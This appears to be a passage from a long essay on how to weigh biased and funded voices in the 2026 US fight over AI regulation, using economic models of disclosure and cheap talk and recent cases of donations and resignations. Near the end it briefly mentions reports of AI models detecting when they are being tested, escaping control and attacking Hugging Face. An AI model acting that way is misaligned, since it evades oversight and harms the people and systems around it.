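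A company can also choose which true statements to make. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that work on AI safety can help companies avoid or soften regulation. The paper borrows the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between technologies that help a company stay outside existing laws and those that help it shape future ones. Training a model on artificial data to avoid rules about personal information is an example of the first kind. The paper puts safety evaluations in the second group, because a company that runs its own tests can present itself as the technical authority and its voluntary commitments as a substitute for binding rules.

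Their examples include Anthropic as well as its rivals. Writing about California's SB 1047 in 2024, Amodei said the "nascency" of the science of evaluation was a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early. OpenAI had used the same word in 2023, when it urged the government to focus on improving evaluations. Google told European officials that privacy-protecting technologies would make it difficult to give regulators direct access to data.

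Each of these statements may well be true. The science of evaluation was young in 2024, and Yew and Judge don't claim that the safety tools fail or that the companies are insincere. But a young science could equally be a reason to require companies to open their models to outside researchers, so that it matures faster. Someone who hears only the companies' conclusion gets a slanted picture, even if the companies are honest and their premise is true.

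### How far the findings carry over to AI

The drug findings apply most directly when an AI company tests its own product. Like a drug company, it can choose the question, the comparison and the results it publishes. The findings also apply, to a lesser degree, to an outside evaluator who depends on the company for access to a model.

Most AI advocacy concerns forecasts, and funding could influence these more than it influences clinical trials. Sponsorship raised the rate of favourable results by about a quarter in trials, which limit what researchers can plausibly say. Industry ties went with a sevenfold difference in review articles, which leave more room for judgement, and a forecast about AI in 2035 leaves even more. The comparison is only suggestive, since tobacco companies fought for decades to protect a product that kills its users, and few industries have behaved as badly.

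It would also be much harder to say who was wrong. By 1998 most scientists accepted that passive smoking causes disease, so when Barnes and Bero found a gap between two groups of reviewers, readers could tell which group was wrong. Nobody can yet check whether frontier AI will cause a catastrophe or whether audits would make the United States lose its lead over China. If company-funded writers put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and foundation-funded writers put it at 20%, the gap would show that opinions differ with funding, but either group could be closer to the truth, and both could be far off.

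Drug researchers can also compare industry studies with studies by people who had little to gain from the result. In AI, many people who aren't paid by companies rely on grants from philanthropists who worry about AI, and those philanthropists chose whom to fund. A fair comparison would need a third group that neither companies nor these philanthropists fund.

None of these studies measured the effect of funding on safety organisations. Selection is very likely, because a foundation that worries about AI will look for researchers who share the worry. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was warning about advanced AI more than a decade before Coefficient Giving first funded it. The grants can't have created that opinion, but they helped people who held it to hire staff and publish more.

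Whether grants also change conclusions is an open question. Young researchers may drift towards topics that foundations fund, and an organisation may hesitate to criticise Anthropic if its main donor's fortune includes Anthropic shares. But the Center for AI Safety publicly attacked Anthropic just before the company sold its shares. Yew and Judge also criticise how companies use evaluations, a field that Coefficient Giving supports, although both have posts at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, which the same funder helped to launch in 2016.

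Two examples can't rule out a general effect on what people say across hundreds of grants. They also don't show whether funding changes who gets heard, which is harder to observe because nobody can count the papers that sceptics of AI risk would have written with the same money.

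## Do two biased sides give a listener the truth?

Two biased sides can give a listener the truth if they disagree about the question, hold evidence that anyone can check, and can afford to show it. Parts of the AI dispute meet these conditions, but forecasts of catastrophe don't, because nobody can check them yet. On several other questions, the two sides have the same bias or no reason to speak.

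### How rivals can end up revealing everything

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts made the classic argument for relying on biased sources. They assumed that an interested party can hide evidence but can't forge it. If that is true, even a single party will struggle to hide anything from a shrewd listener.

Suppose an AI company has tested a model for dangerous abilities and scored it from 0 (harmless) to 10. A company with a 0 will publish its score. Legislators then know that a silent company scored at least 1, so a company with a 1 publishes too, to avoid being taken for something worse. The same reasoning applies to a 2, a 3 and so on. Only a company with a 10 has nothing to gain by publishing, so legislators can infer its score from its silence.

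This works only if legislators know that the company has a score and which way it would like to mislead them. If the company has an informed rival, they don't need to know either of these things. When the evidence so far makes the model look safer than it is, supporters of AI rules have a reason to produce the document that corrects it, and when the evidence makes the model look too dangerous, the company does. Even naive legislators therefore reach the right answer, so this result is the best theoretical support for the symmetry claim.

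*Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) reaches a similar result for rivals who choose which investigations to run. When one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, the two reveal everything under most preferences. But the listener in the model understands how each investigation works and sees the result, which a voter watching an advertisement rarely does.

### Why partisans look harder for evidence

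Milgrom and Roberts assumed that the parties already had the evidence. In *Advocates* (1999), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole asked who would gather it.

Suppose a legislature is considering an audit rule. One search might find evidence that the rule is needed, and another might find evidence that it costs too much. Each search takes $10,000 worth of effort and has a 50% chance of success. The legislature can't observe effort, so it pays a bonus when evidence changes its policy. The policy changes only when there is evidence on one side but not the other.

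A neutral investigator who makes one search has a 50% chance of the bonus. If she makes both searches, her chance is still 50%, because the policy stays the same if both succeed or both fail. The second search costs her $10,000 without improving her chance of the bonus, so no bonus, however large, would persuade her to make it.

Now suppose the legislature hires two advocates and pays each one only if the policy moves toward that advocate's side. An advocate wins by finding evidence when the other doesn't, which happens 25% of the time. A $40,000 bonus is therefore worth $10,000 on average, enough to cover the cost of searching, so both advocates search.

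Some of this digging has happened in the AI dispute, where a group that favours AI rules helped to expose Build American AI's fake accounts. A neutral body might never have looked for them. But in Dewatripont and Tirole's model, somebody sets the rewards so that both sides search. Nobody does that in politics, where each side looks hardest for whatever its donors want to know. An advocate who finds evidence for the other side also has good reason to keep quiet about it, so the legislature will see it only if the opponent finds it too.

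### When nobody can check the claim

An expert can forecast any number and nobody can prove it false for years, so a forecast isn't the kind of evidence these models require. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analysed an adviser who can say anything without penalty.

Suppose an expert knows the size of a risk, which the listener thinks is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The expert wants the listener to believe a figure 10 points above the truth. If the listener took exact figures at face value, the expert would add 10 to each one. The listener would then subtract 10, the expert would add 20 instead, and the figures would soon be no use to the listener.

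The expert can still communicate by being vague. Suppose she says "low" for any risk below 30 and "high" for anything above it. A listener who hears "low" estimates 15, the middle of the range, and one who hears "high" estimates 65. When the risk is exactly 30, she wants the listener to believe it is 40, which is 25 points from either estimate, so she doesn't mind which word she uses. Below 30 she prefers "low" and above 30 she prefers "high", so the listener can believe her. She could credibly use five categories if her bias were only 2 points, but none of her reports would be informative if it were 25 points or more.

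When someone with a large stake puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3% or 30%, the listener may learn little more than whether the speaker wants people to worry less or more about it.

*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) considers a listener who hears from two biased experts in turn. Consulting both is always worthwhile if their biases are opposed, but never if they lean the same way. Even opposed experts don't reveal everything in one round of statements, though they can in a longer debate that allows rebuttal.

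The AI campaigns' spending has produced very little rebuttal, since their election advertisements mostly avoided AI. The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill was more useful to a listener, because the company and its critics answered each other's specific objections.

### When lying costs something, and so does candour

Most claims about AI policy fall between verifiable evidence and talk with no penalty for lying. A company that misstates its compliance costs may damage its reputation or face a lawsuit, but a listener can't easily check the figure. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) studies this middle case by making the penalty grow with the size of the lie.

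In one example, a source wants a listener to approve something whose value to the listener may be positive or negative. The source tells the truth when the value is clearly good or clearly bad. When the value is between −0.1 and 0.1, the source reports 0.1, and the listener approves. At −0.1, the source gains 0.7 from approval and loses 0.7 by lying, so it has no reason to lie about anything worse. The listener therefore wrongly approves everything between −0.1 and 0.

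With the same numbers, a stricter listener would do better. A listener who refuses to approve anything reported below about 0.21 never approves something harmful, because the source would lose more than it could gain by exaggerating that far from a negative value. Sanesi and Vaccari point out that a sufficiently sceptical listener can get almost full information from a single biased source, and may even do better than with two.

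Most listeners aren't that strict. For them, Sanesi and Vaccari found that adding an opposed source helps if the new source faces a large enough penalty for lying, because it then restrains the first source without adding many distortions of its own. So it matters where a company speaks. Anthropic's shareholders can sue over a misleading prospectus, but a misleading super PAC advertisement about policy carries almost no penalty, so a second network that pays for similar advertisements does little to help voters find the truth.

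Telling the truth can be expensive too, because detailed safety results take staff to prepare and may show rivals how a company builds its models. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, considered parties who can't lie but can stay silent, and who may have nothing to report. Even without disclosure costs, that last possibility weakens Milgrom and Roberts' argument. Suppose 80 of 100 companies have run a test, half of those 80 got bad results, and only those with good results publish. Of the 60 silent companies, 40 are hiding bad results and 20 never ran the test, so a listener can't conclude from a company's silence that its results were bad.

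When disclosure is costly, each party also reveals less if it expects the other to reveal more. The other party's evidence will probably move the listener towards the truth anyway, so paying to publish seems less worthwhile. Kartik and colleagues showed that adding a second party can leave the listener worse off, even when the two parties have opposite interests.

The effect reverses when silence costs money. Each party then reveals more because the other does. The paper's example is the $70 million that US regulators fined Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. The duty to report serious incidents under California's SB 53 works similarly. The two camps are fighting partly over reporting rules, which would also make the rest of the argument more informative.

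### Which AI questions meet the conditions?

The answer varies too much by question for a verdict on the whole debate:

| Question | Can a listener check the answer? | Do the two sides want opposite answers believed? |
|---|---|---|
| Do two state laws conflict? | Yes, by reading them | Yes |
| What would an audit rule cost a developer? | Partly, from the developer's own records | Only partly, since Anthropic would pay too |
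| What can current AI models do? | Mostly, by testing them | Often not |
| Will AI cause a catastrophe? | Not yet | Mostly |
| What does a data centre add to local electricity bills? | Mostly, from utility records | No, since AI companies in both camps need data centres |

The two national networks can afford to answer each other because they spent broadly similar sums in 2026, but a local group facing one of Meta's state committees can't. Groups often lack knowledge more than money, though. A safety nonprofit with $10 million still can't see how long an audit would delay an OpenAI model. Anthropic could estimate this well because it builds similar models, so it is the most useful source for challenging an inflated figure for the delay. But it would face the same audits, which also gives it some reason to let an inflated figure stand.

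If the two sides might collude, officials can guard against it in how they consult them. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) compares ways of consulting interested parties and finds that hearing opposed ones in public, one after another, is efficient and robust to collusion. A congressional committee could easily do this by giving each witness the other's written testimony. It would still have to find witnesses who disagree, though. Anthropic's shareholders and OpenAI's, for instance, would both lose from a ban on training larger models.

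These models also assume that the listener wants to learn the truth. *Clueless Politicians* analyses a policymaker who cares about both good policy and political contributions, and who decides how much to learn before two opposed groups start paying. This policymaker can gain by staying uninformed, because both groups offer contributions when the decision seems open. The paper notes that the staff of the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, fell from 5,196 to 3,350 while contributions from political action committees nearly tripled. Congress let its own source of information shrink as its members raised more from interested parties, though the timing alone doesn't show that the two are linked.

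### What averaging does to bias

Averaging two biased estimates gives the right answer only if one is too low by as much as the other is too high. Suppose the true risk of some accident is 10%. One side says 4%, which is 6 points too low, and the other says 12%, which is 2 points too high. A listener who splits the difference, as people who say the two sides cancel out often recommend, gets 8%, which is still 2 points too low.

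Averaging the two claims also rewards exaggeration. If the first side lowers its claim from 4% to 0%, the average falls to 6%, though the risk has not changed. A side that expects the listener to average the claims can shift the average half a point in its favor for every point it exaggerates.

Averaging two sources doesn't remove an error they share. If AI could do 20% of office work within five years, but an AI company on each side of the fight says 35%, the average is still 35%. Suppose the two sources have individual biases *a* and *b* and a shared bias *s*. Their average equals the truth plus *s* plus (*a* + *b*)/2. Opposite interests may reduce the last term, but they don't change *s*.

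OpenAI and Anthropic both have a reason to overstate what AI will do, because confident forecasts attract customers and investors. Many safety campaigners have nothing to sell, but they have a similar reason to overstate it, since weak AI wouldn't need strict rules. They may all still be right. Outsiders can test current models, and rapid progress may justify bold forecasts. But agreement between two AI companies isn't independent confirmation. An investor who has bet against AI shares would offer a more useful second opinion, with an equally obvious bias in the other direction.

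### How to correct for a bias

A listener who knows roughly how each source leans can do better by correcting each claim than by averaging the two. Suppose an investor writes under her own name that a risk is 4%. The listener knows what she owns, expects her figure to be about 6 points too low, and corrects it to 10%. A nonprofit with secret donors says the risk is 14%. The listener guesses that this figure is about 2 points too high and corrects it to 12%.

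The corrections aren't equally reliable, because the investor's interests are public and the nonprofit's donors could be almost anyone. Statisticians measure uncertainty by variance, the average squared error. If ordinary mistakes give each statement a variance of 1, and uncertainty about bias adds 1 for the investor and 9 for the nonprofit, the total variance is 2 for the investor's statement and 10 for the nonprofit's.

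If the two errors are independent, the best weights are proportional to 1/2 and 1/10, or 5/6 for the investor and 1/6 for the nonprofit. The combined estimate is 10.3%, with a variance of about 1.7, compared with 3 for an equal average of the corrected figures and 2 for the investor's alone. The nonprofit's statement therefore still helps a little. But the investor's gets five times the weight, even though her bias is three times as large, because the listener knows her bias well enough to subtract it and can only guess at the nonprofit's.

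If the nonprofit made 100 separate statements, their ordinary mistakes would nearly average out, but the uncertainty about its bias would remain. The average would have a variance of 9.01, still far higher than that of a single statement from the investor.

Hidden funding can also make one funder's view look like several independent views. *How the insiders win* (Bownds, 2021) summarises research by Marianne Bertrand and colleagues on comments that companies and nonprofits sent to US regulators. A nonprofit was more likely to comment on the same rules as a company soon after the company gave it money. Its comments also resembled the company's more closely than other nonprofits' comments did. When a company's recent grantees also commented on a rule, the regulator's discussion of the final rule was more similar to the company's comments.

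Companies may partly have chosen nonprofits that already agreed with them, but a regulator who doesn't know about the grants will be overconfident either way. Three independent sources as uncertain as the nonprofit above would have a combined variance of 3.3, compared with 9.3 if they all shared the same hidden bias.

However, revealing a source's interests can also leave listeners with less information. Onuchic's *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (2021) considers a seller whose profit varies from product to product. While buyers don't know which products are most profitable, the seller can use honest information to steer them toward those products. If the seller can commit in advance to a policy on what to reveal, telling buyers the profits stops the steering, and the seller may then tell them less. Without such a commitment, transparency always makes the seller's disclosures more informative,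 though the seller may put less effort into learning about the products. Political groups seldom bind themselves to publish whatever they find, so the case without commitment fits them better.

According to *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026), several earlier papers found that a listener can benefit when an adviser's bias stays uncertain. An adviser known to be extreme can communicate almost nothing, as in Crawford and Sobel's model, but one who might be moderate can still say something useful. However, the listener in these models knows that the adviser may be biased and how large the bias might be, while someone who watches a paid influencer without suspecting the payment knows neither.

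A group may be able to solve much of this problem without naming its donors. *Anonymous Accountability* (2026) describes a regulator who asks a panel of named experts whether something is dangerous. The regulator learns how many of them have a conflict of interest in each direction, but not which ones. If the experts would report the same way whether or not their individual conflicts were disclosed, the regulator learns as much about the danger from these counts as from a full list. Public First Action and Build American AI could try something similar by having an auditor confirm what fraction of their money comes from people who own AI stock. That would protect a donor who fears retaliation and still reduce the listener's uncertainty.

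### Questions on which neither side speaks

Changing how much weight each side's claims get can't help with a question that neither side has addressed. Milgrom and Roberts's result depends on somebody gaining from correcting each mistake, and Dewatripont and Tirole's depends on somebody being rewarded for each search for evidence. Often, none of the main funders of the AI campaigns has either incentive on behalf of workers, artists or people who live near data centres.

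AI companies in both camps sell products that employers can use to replace staff. Dario Amodei did warn in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. His warning may be sincere and useful, but it also signals to employers how capable the product is, and it leaves out what a call-centre worker would want in return. The teachers' unions behind Guardrails Alliance can speak for teachers, but they know much less about call centres.

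Artists have a dispute with companies on both sides, because OpenAI and Anthropic both trained models on copyrighted work. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books. Large publishers and record labels can afford their own lawyers, but their interests differ from those of the people they publish. A publisher may be happy to license its whole catalogue for training at a price that leaves an illustrator with very little.

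Suppose a data centre adds $10 a month to the electricity bills of 50,000 nearby households. Together they lose $6 million a year, but each loses only $120, too little to pay for an expert. Neither AI network gains anything by measuring the increase, so a legislator who hears only from the two networks may never learn of it, even though it's much easier to check than a forecast about catastrophe.

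Better information on the questions the two sides do contest wouldn't fix this. Even the broadest welfare measure in Sanesi and Vaccari's model counts only the effects on the listener and the two sources, so it would leave out the 50,000 households.

Legislatures can pay for the missing advocate themselves. Many American states do this for electricity customers, through a public office that represents them when a utility asks to raise its rates. The office has its own lawyers and experts, and can demand the utility's records. A state could have the same office question AI companies about data centres, and set up a similar office for workers.

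## How much should a listener discount each side?

The more likely a speaker would be to make a claim even if it were false, the more a listener should discount it. Paid advocates on both sides of the AI dispute would say much the same thing either way, so their word alone should hardly change anyone's mind. Speakers who lose something significant by speaking deserve more weight, although their sacrifice is better evidence that they are sincere than that they are right. There are also fewer such speakers than one would expect from the headlines.

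### Three ways to treat a speaker's money

Some people would ignore funding altogether. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman made the best-known case for this in 1993, when medical journals were starting to ask authors about their financial interests. He called the practice a "new McCarthyism in science" because it encouraged readers to judge a study by its author instead of its methods. His argument is stronger for AI, because almost everyone who has built a frontier model was paid by a company that sells one. A listener who dismissed all interested parties would hear only from people who know much less.

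OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) similarly says that the company's policy views "should be judged by what we say and do publicly". But it also says that advocacy groups should be honest about whom they represent, which would hardly matter if listeners ought to ignore whom a group represents.

Others would discount both sides equally. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* complains that paid influencers are helping to decide whether OpenAI or Anthropic gets to write AI policy, when "neither" is apparently not an option. The best argument for equal treatment is that listeners are bad at comparing interests, and a flat discount keeps them from favoring the side they already agree with. In 2002 the psychologist Emily Pronin and two colleagues found that people think they are less biased than the average person. Someone who supports AI rules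 will easily find reasons why Marc Andreessen's investments matter and Dustin Moskovitz's don't, and someone who opposes the rules will do the reverse.

It also doesn't reward candour, because a donor who signs her name gets the same discount as one who gives anonymously through a nonprofit.

The remaining answer is to discount each side in proportion to its stake and its secrecy. A conservative writing in Compact in 2025 saw the industry's power as the main difference between the sides. He said the "vast force" the industry complained about was mostly parents, child safety advocates and under-resourced state lawmakers, but he wrote before Anthropic gave $40 million to the side favouring regulation. Transformer, whose own funders favour that side, criticises it for secrecy. It finds Public First Action's use of a 501(c)(4) "even more striking" compared with Leading the Future, whose largest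 donors are on the public record.

This answer is the closest to right, but the size of a stake is an imperfect guide to how far to discount someone. Having either $1 million or $1 billion at risk is enough to make most people shade the truth, so an investor with the larger stake isn't a thousand times less believable.

### When the source of a claim matters

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy, a term usually traced to a 1934 logic textbook by Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel. Suppose somebody argues that a particular start-up with $10 million in revenue is exempt from SB 53's heaviest duties because the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from them. Anyone can look up the threshold and the revenue, and the conclusion follows whether the speaker works for Anthropic or Andreessen Horowitz.

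Now suppose somebody argues that an audit would give China the lead, because it would delay an American model by a year and a delay that long would put China ahead. This argument is just as valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. But the listener can't check either premise and has to take the speaker's word for both, so the speaker's interest matters a great deal.

Interest also affects which evidence a speaker presents, so a listener who has checked every stated fact still needs to ask what is missing.

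A listener who distrusts a speaker should go back to what they believed before hearing the claim. This discounting becomes a fallacy only if the listener goes further and concludes that the claim is false.

### Putting a number on the discount

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a new AI system is dangerous. An advocate for AI rules would call it dangerous 95% of the time if it is and 80% of the time if it isn't. An employee who owns shares in the developer could lose money and perhaps her job by speaking up, so she would call it dangerous only 30% of the time if it is and 5% of the time if it isn't. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

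Out of 100 such systems, 20 would be dangerous and 80 would not:

| Speaker | Warnings about the 20 dangerous systems | Warnings about the 80 safe systems | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocate | 19 | 64 | 23% |
| Employee with shares | 6 | 4 | 60% |

The advocate's warning therefore moves the listener from 20% to about 23%, and the employee's moves the listener to 60%.

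Statisticians get the same answer with a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of hearing a claim if it is true divided by the chance of hearing it if it is false. The ratio is 95/80, or about 1.2, for the advocate and 30/5, or 6, for the employee. The listener starts with odds of 1 to 4 and multiplies them by the ratio, so a ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged. The employee's ratio raises them to 6 to 4, or a 60% chance that the claim is true.

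The employee's warning is worth more than the advocate's because she raises so few false alarms. But she warns about only 6 of the 20 dangerous systems, while the advocate warns about 19.

The positions reverse when the two don't warn. The advocate raises no alarm about 1 dangerous system and 16 safe ones, so her silence after looking at a system should lower the listener's estimate to about 6%. The employee raises no alarm about 14 dangerous systems and 76 safe ones, so her silence lowers it only to about 16%. The right discount therefore applies to a particular claim rather than to everything a person or side says. An industry lobbyist deserves more attention when admitting that a rule would be cheap than when calling it ruinous.

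The same arithmetic applies to anonymous warnings. Suppose the listener thinks the advocate and the employee are equally likely to be behind one. The average chance of hearing it is then 62.5% if the system is dangerous and 42.5% if it isn't, so hearing it raises the listener's estimate of the probability of danger to 27%. Anonymity removes most of the employee's credibility and slightly increases the advocate's. The last section's weighting of known and hidden bias supports the same conclusion.

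A speaker's record is the best guide to these percentages. If a trade association has called nine of the last ten state AI bills ruinous, including the mild ones, it will probably call the next one ruinous too. The same goes for a safety group that has called every new model reckless.

### OpenAI's employees and their president

American courts use a version of this reasoning. They usually exclude hearsay, but Rule 804 of the Federal Rules of Evidence admits some statements by unavailable witnesses. One kind is the statement against interest, which is so damaging to the speaker's own finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it was true. The speaker may still be sincerely mistaken.

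Some OpenAI employees have given money to the opposite side from Greg Brockman, the company's president. Pho and Waldron (2026) compared his political gifts with those of his staff in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Brockman had funded Leading the Future, which spent heavily against Alex Bores. But Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, gave $200,000 to a super PAC that supported Bores. Sixteen employees gave another $86,000 to Bores's campaign, and seventeen gave $93,000 to Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047. Seven employees had also given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, according to Fearn (2026) in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*.

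The dollar total would give a misleading picture of opinion at the company. Transformer, which counts somewhat less than Pho and Waldron do, puts employees' gifts to federal candidates and committees at $12.6 million. Brockman's half of the couple's gift makes up 99% of that. Of the other 38 contributions, 37 went to Wiener or Bores.

These gifts are good evidence of sincerity, because the donors spent their own money to support rules that would bind their employer. A donor with, say, $5 million in OpenAI shares would lose $50,000 if a rule cut the company's value by 1%. A $200,000 gift costs the donor four times as much, whether or not the rule passes.

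The risk to their careers was probably smaller. Zhao Li, who studies corporate politics at New York University, told Pho and Waldron that such employees are hard to replace and presumably have job security. They also had influence. In *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, Lovely (2026) attributes Brockman's retreat from his second gift to staff pressure. OpenAI says employees may donate as they like and speak only for themselves when they do.

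A few dozen donors also can't represent a company with thousands of employees. Fearn describes the Guardrails donors as researchers whose job is to study AI's risks, and people who worry about those risks are more likely to take such a job, so a listener can't infer from their gifts what the company's engineers think.

Anthropic's employees gave more to the same causes. Daniel Ziegler, a researcher there, gave $790,000 to the super PAC that Ceron Uribe supported. Ceron Uribe's smaller gift is still better evidence of independent judgement, because he was defying his company's president, while Ziegler was giving in line with his employer's policy.

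### A resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 is the clearest case of someone giving up money. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have owned any of the shares the company had promised him, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). The company was already preparing to go public, so he could guess what the shares might be worth. He had written that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, adding, "This is not a marketing stunt".

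Coxon told Axios that he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation for Anthropic, but he still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. A warning about the whole industry ought to hurt those shares too, though he could gain if frightened customers leave Anthropic for OpenAI. He has also become famous, which can be worth a lot. The Daily Wire asked who wins from such alarm, which is a fair question even about someone who has lost money.

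He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he was worried about what racing would lead to later. This concession weakens his own story, and someone trying to damage the company or make his exit look dramatic would probably have left it out.

Fortune (2026) thought that losing his shares protected Coxon from the charge of profiteering, but criticized his post for directing its main appeal at other researchers and leaving important questions unanswered. In a discussion reported in 凤凰网科技's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), TechCrunch editor Anthony Ha similarly said that Coxon had made a professional sacrifice that executives who talk about risk had not.

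What Coxon gave up by speaking makes it much less likely that he was lying, but it does less to rule out a mistake. Suppose that he would have spoken only if he believed the warning, and that a researcher surrounded by worried colleagues would come to believe it 60% of the time if it were true and 30% if it were false. The likelihood ratio is then 2, which raises a listener's confidence in the warning from 20% to 33%. That is a larger increase than the advocate in the earlier example produces, but it leaves the listener well short of 60%. Coxon's specific observations may be worth more than his conclusion. Outside researchers can check, for example, his statement that models now routinely detect when someone is testing them.

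### Are Anthropic's warnings against its interest?

Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon on the night Coxon resigned. Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. In a post that the computer scientist Cal Newport quotes critically, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

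Many critics think a warning like that from a company's own staff serves the company's interest, even though it looks like a statement against interest. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that warnings of extinction also advertise the technology's extraordinary power. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) adds that the warnings haven't hurt business, because a machine that could destroy everyone sounds like one worth a huge investment. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, reported that within the same fortnight in June, Anthropic and OpenAI each called for a global slowdown, released a new flagship model and filed to go public.

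Anthropic's share sale gives the critics some support. A draft of its prospectus spent 80 pages on risks, including the end of humanity, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* (2026). Investors bought $81.3 billion of shares anyway, and the price closed 17% above the offer on the first day, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). But the buyers had heard such warnings for years and had plenty of other reasons to want the shares, so the sale can't show that the warnings attracted anyone.

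The prospectus is weak evidence about the danger because securities law requires a company to list what could go wrong. Companies may be sued for leaving out a risk but seldom for exaggerating one. Anthropic's lawyers would probably have listed the risk of extinction whether they thought the chance was 10% or 0.1%.

Some voluntary warnings deserve more discounting than others. "Our models are powerful enough to be dangerous" flatters the company and might work as marketing. Hubinger also made an admission that is harder to use that way, writing that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and is not clearly on track to have one. TechCrunch's Kirsten Korosec argued that even accounts of models escaping control advertise what the models can do, though she didn't think companies necessarily planned them as marketing. Her colleague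 Sean O'Kane replied that recent incidents, such as the attack by OpenAI's models on the AI platform Hugging Face, looked more like signs that companies don't fully understand their own systems.

O'Kane has the stronger argument in this exchange, at least about business customers, who want software that does what they tell it. Still, a company that loses nothing by issuing warnings shouldn't get the credit that Coxon does. It would earn that credit by holding back a profitable model because of the danger.

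### What opponents of AI rules have conceded

Opponents have made concessions too, but most of them gave up little. Rozen (2026) reports in *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* that Brockman was one of six technology executives who signed a voluntary safety agreement with President Trump, which commits their companies to work with "independent auditors". Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance told Rozen that some industry leaders express insincere support for regulation because they know where public opinion is. Brockman wrote in a 2025 post that being in favour of AI doesn't mean being against regulation. His signature doesn't show which of them is right, because a company that disliked audits could sign a voluntary agreement and then do very little. Brockman's refusal to make his second gift isn't a sacrifice either, since it saved him and his wife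 $25 million.

Build American AI went slightly further in May 2026, when it supported an Illinois bill to regulate AI. That was a concession from a group that campaigns for federal rules in place of state ones. But according to Gizmodo, it criticised the bill's requirement for outside audits of frontier models, which is probably the part that would cost developers most. It said such audits "will be important, if implemented properly", but warned that they could become politicised.

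David Sacks accepts that product liability should discipline AI companies, but he rejects any system in which the government approves models (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). As a venture capitalist, he could lose money if courts made AI companies pay for the harm they cause. But he was endorsing a kind of law that already exists, and Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies he was criticising, would pay the most.

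By June, some executives who had backed Trump's deregulation were describing his improvised federal controls as worse than anything President Biden had proposed, according to Politico reporting cited in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026). Saying so must have been embarrassing, but it was also in their interest, because a company can plan around a written rule more easily than around a president's next order.

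Joe Lonsdale's company helped fund the Leading the Future network, and he also owns a stake in Anthropic. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he said he was proud of that investment but warned that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI want could create an oligopoly. If he is right, those rules would make his Anthropic shares more valuable, so he was arguing against that part of his wealth. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, is in a similar position when it complains that rules would entrench the largest developers. But both investors also back many smaller companies that could lose from the same rules, so a listener can't tell which way their interests point overall without seeing their full portfolios.

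Unlike Coxon and the OpenAI donors, none of these opponents gave up money to make the concession. That may be partly because opponents have fewer chances to do so. An employee who fears her company's product can resign in protest, but an investor who decides that a rule wouldn't be so bad has no obvious equivalent.

### What happens when advisers admit a conflict

Campaign finance law relies on listeners to make the right correction once they know who is paying. Virtually every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure in the same way, as Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency*, but the evidence that it works is poor.

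In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked volunteers to guess the value of the coins in jars. The guessers saw each jar briefly from a distance, and an adviser who had examined it up close sent them a suggestion. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. The researchers told only some of the guessers when their adviser was paid for high guesses. On average, advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16. Advisers paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when the guesser didn't know about the incentive and about $24 when the guesser did.

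So disclosure roughly doubled the exaggeration. According to Cain and colleagues, advisers inflated their advice because they expected the guessers to discount it, and they also felt freer to exaggerate once the guessers had fair warning. The guessers did discount the advice, but not by enough, and disclosure left them worse off. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) points out that the advisers faced no other pressure to be honest. Lobbyists do face such pressure when they will need the same senator next year.

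The same three researchers, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, ran a follow-up study, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), which Sunita Sah repeated in 2019. Like the original, the replication found little or no sign that disclosure changed how people responded to advice. They didn't discount the advice more, but they didn't become less accurate either. The evidence that disclosure fails to help listeners therefore seems stronger than the evidence that it harms them.

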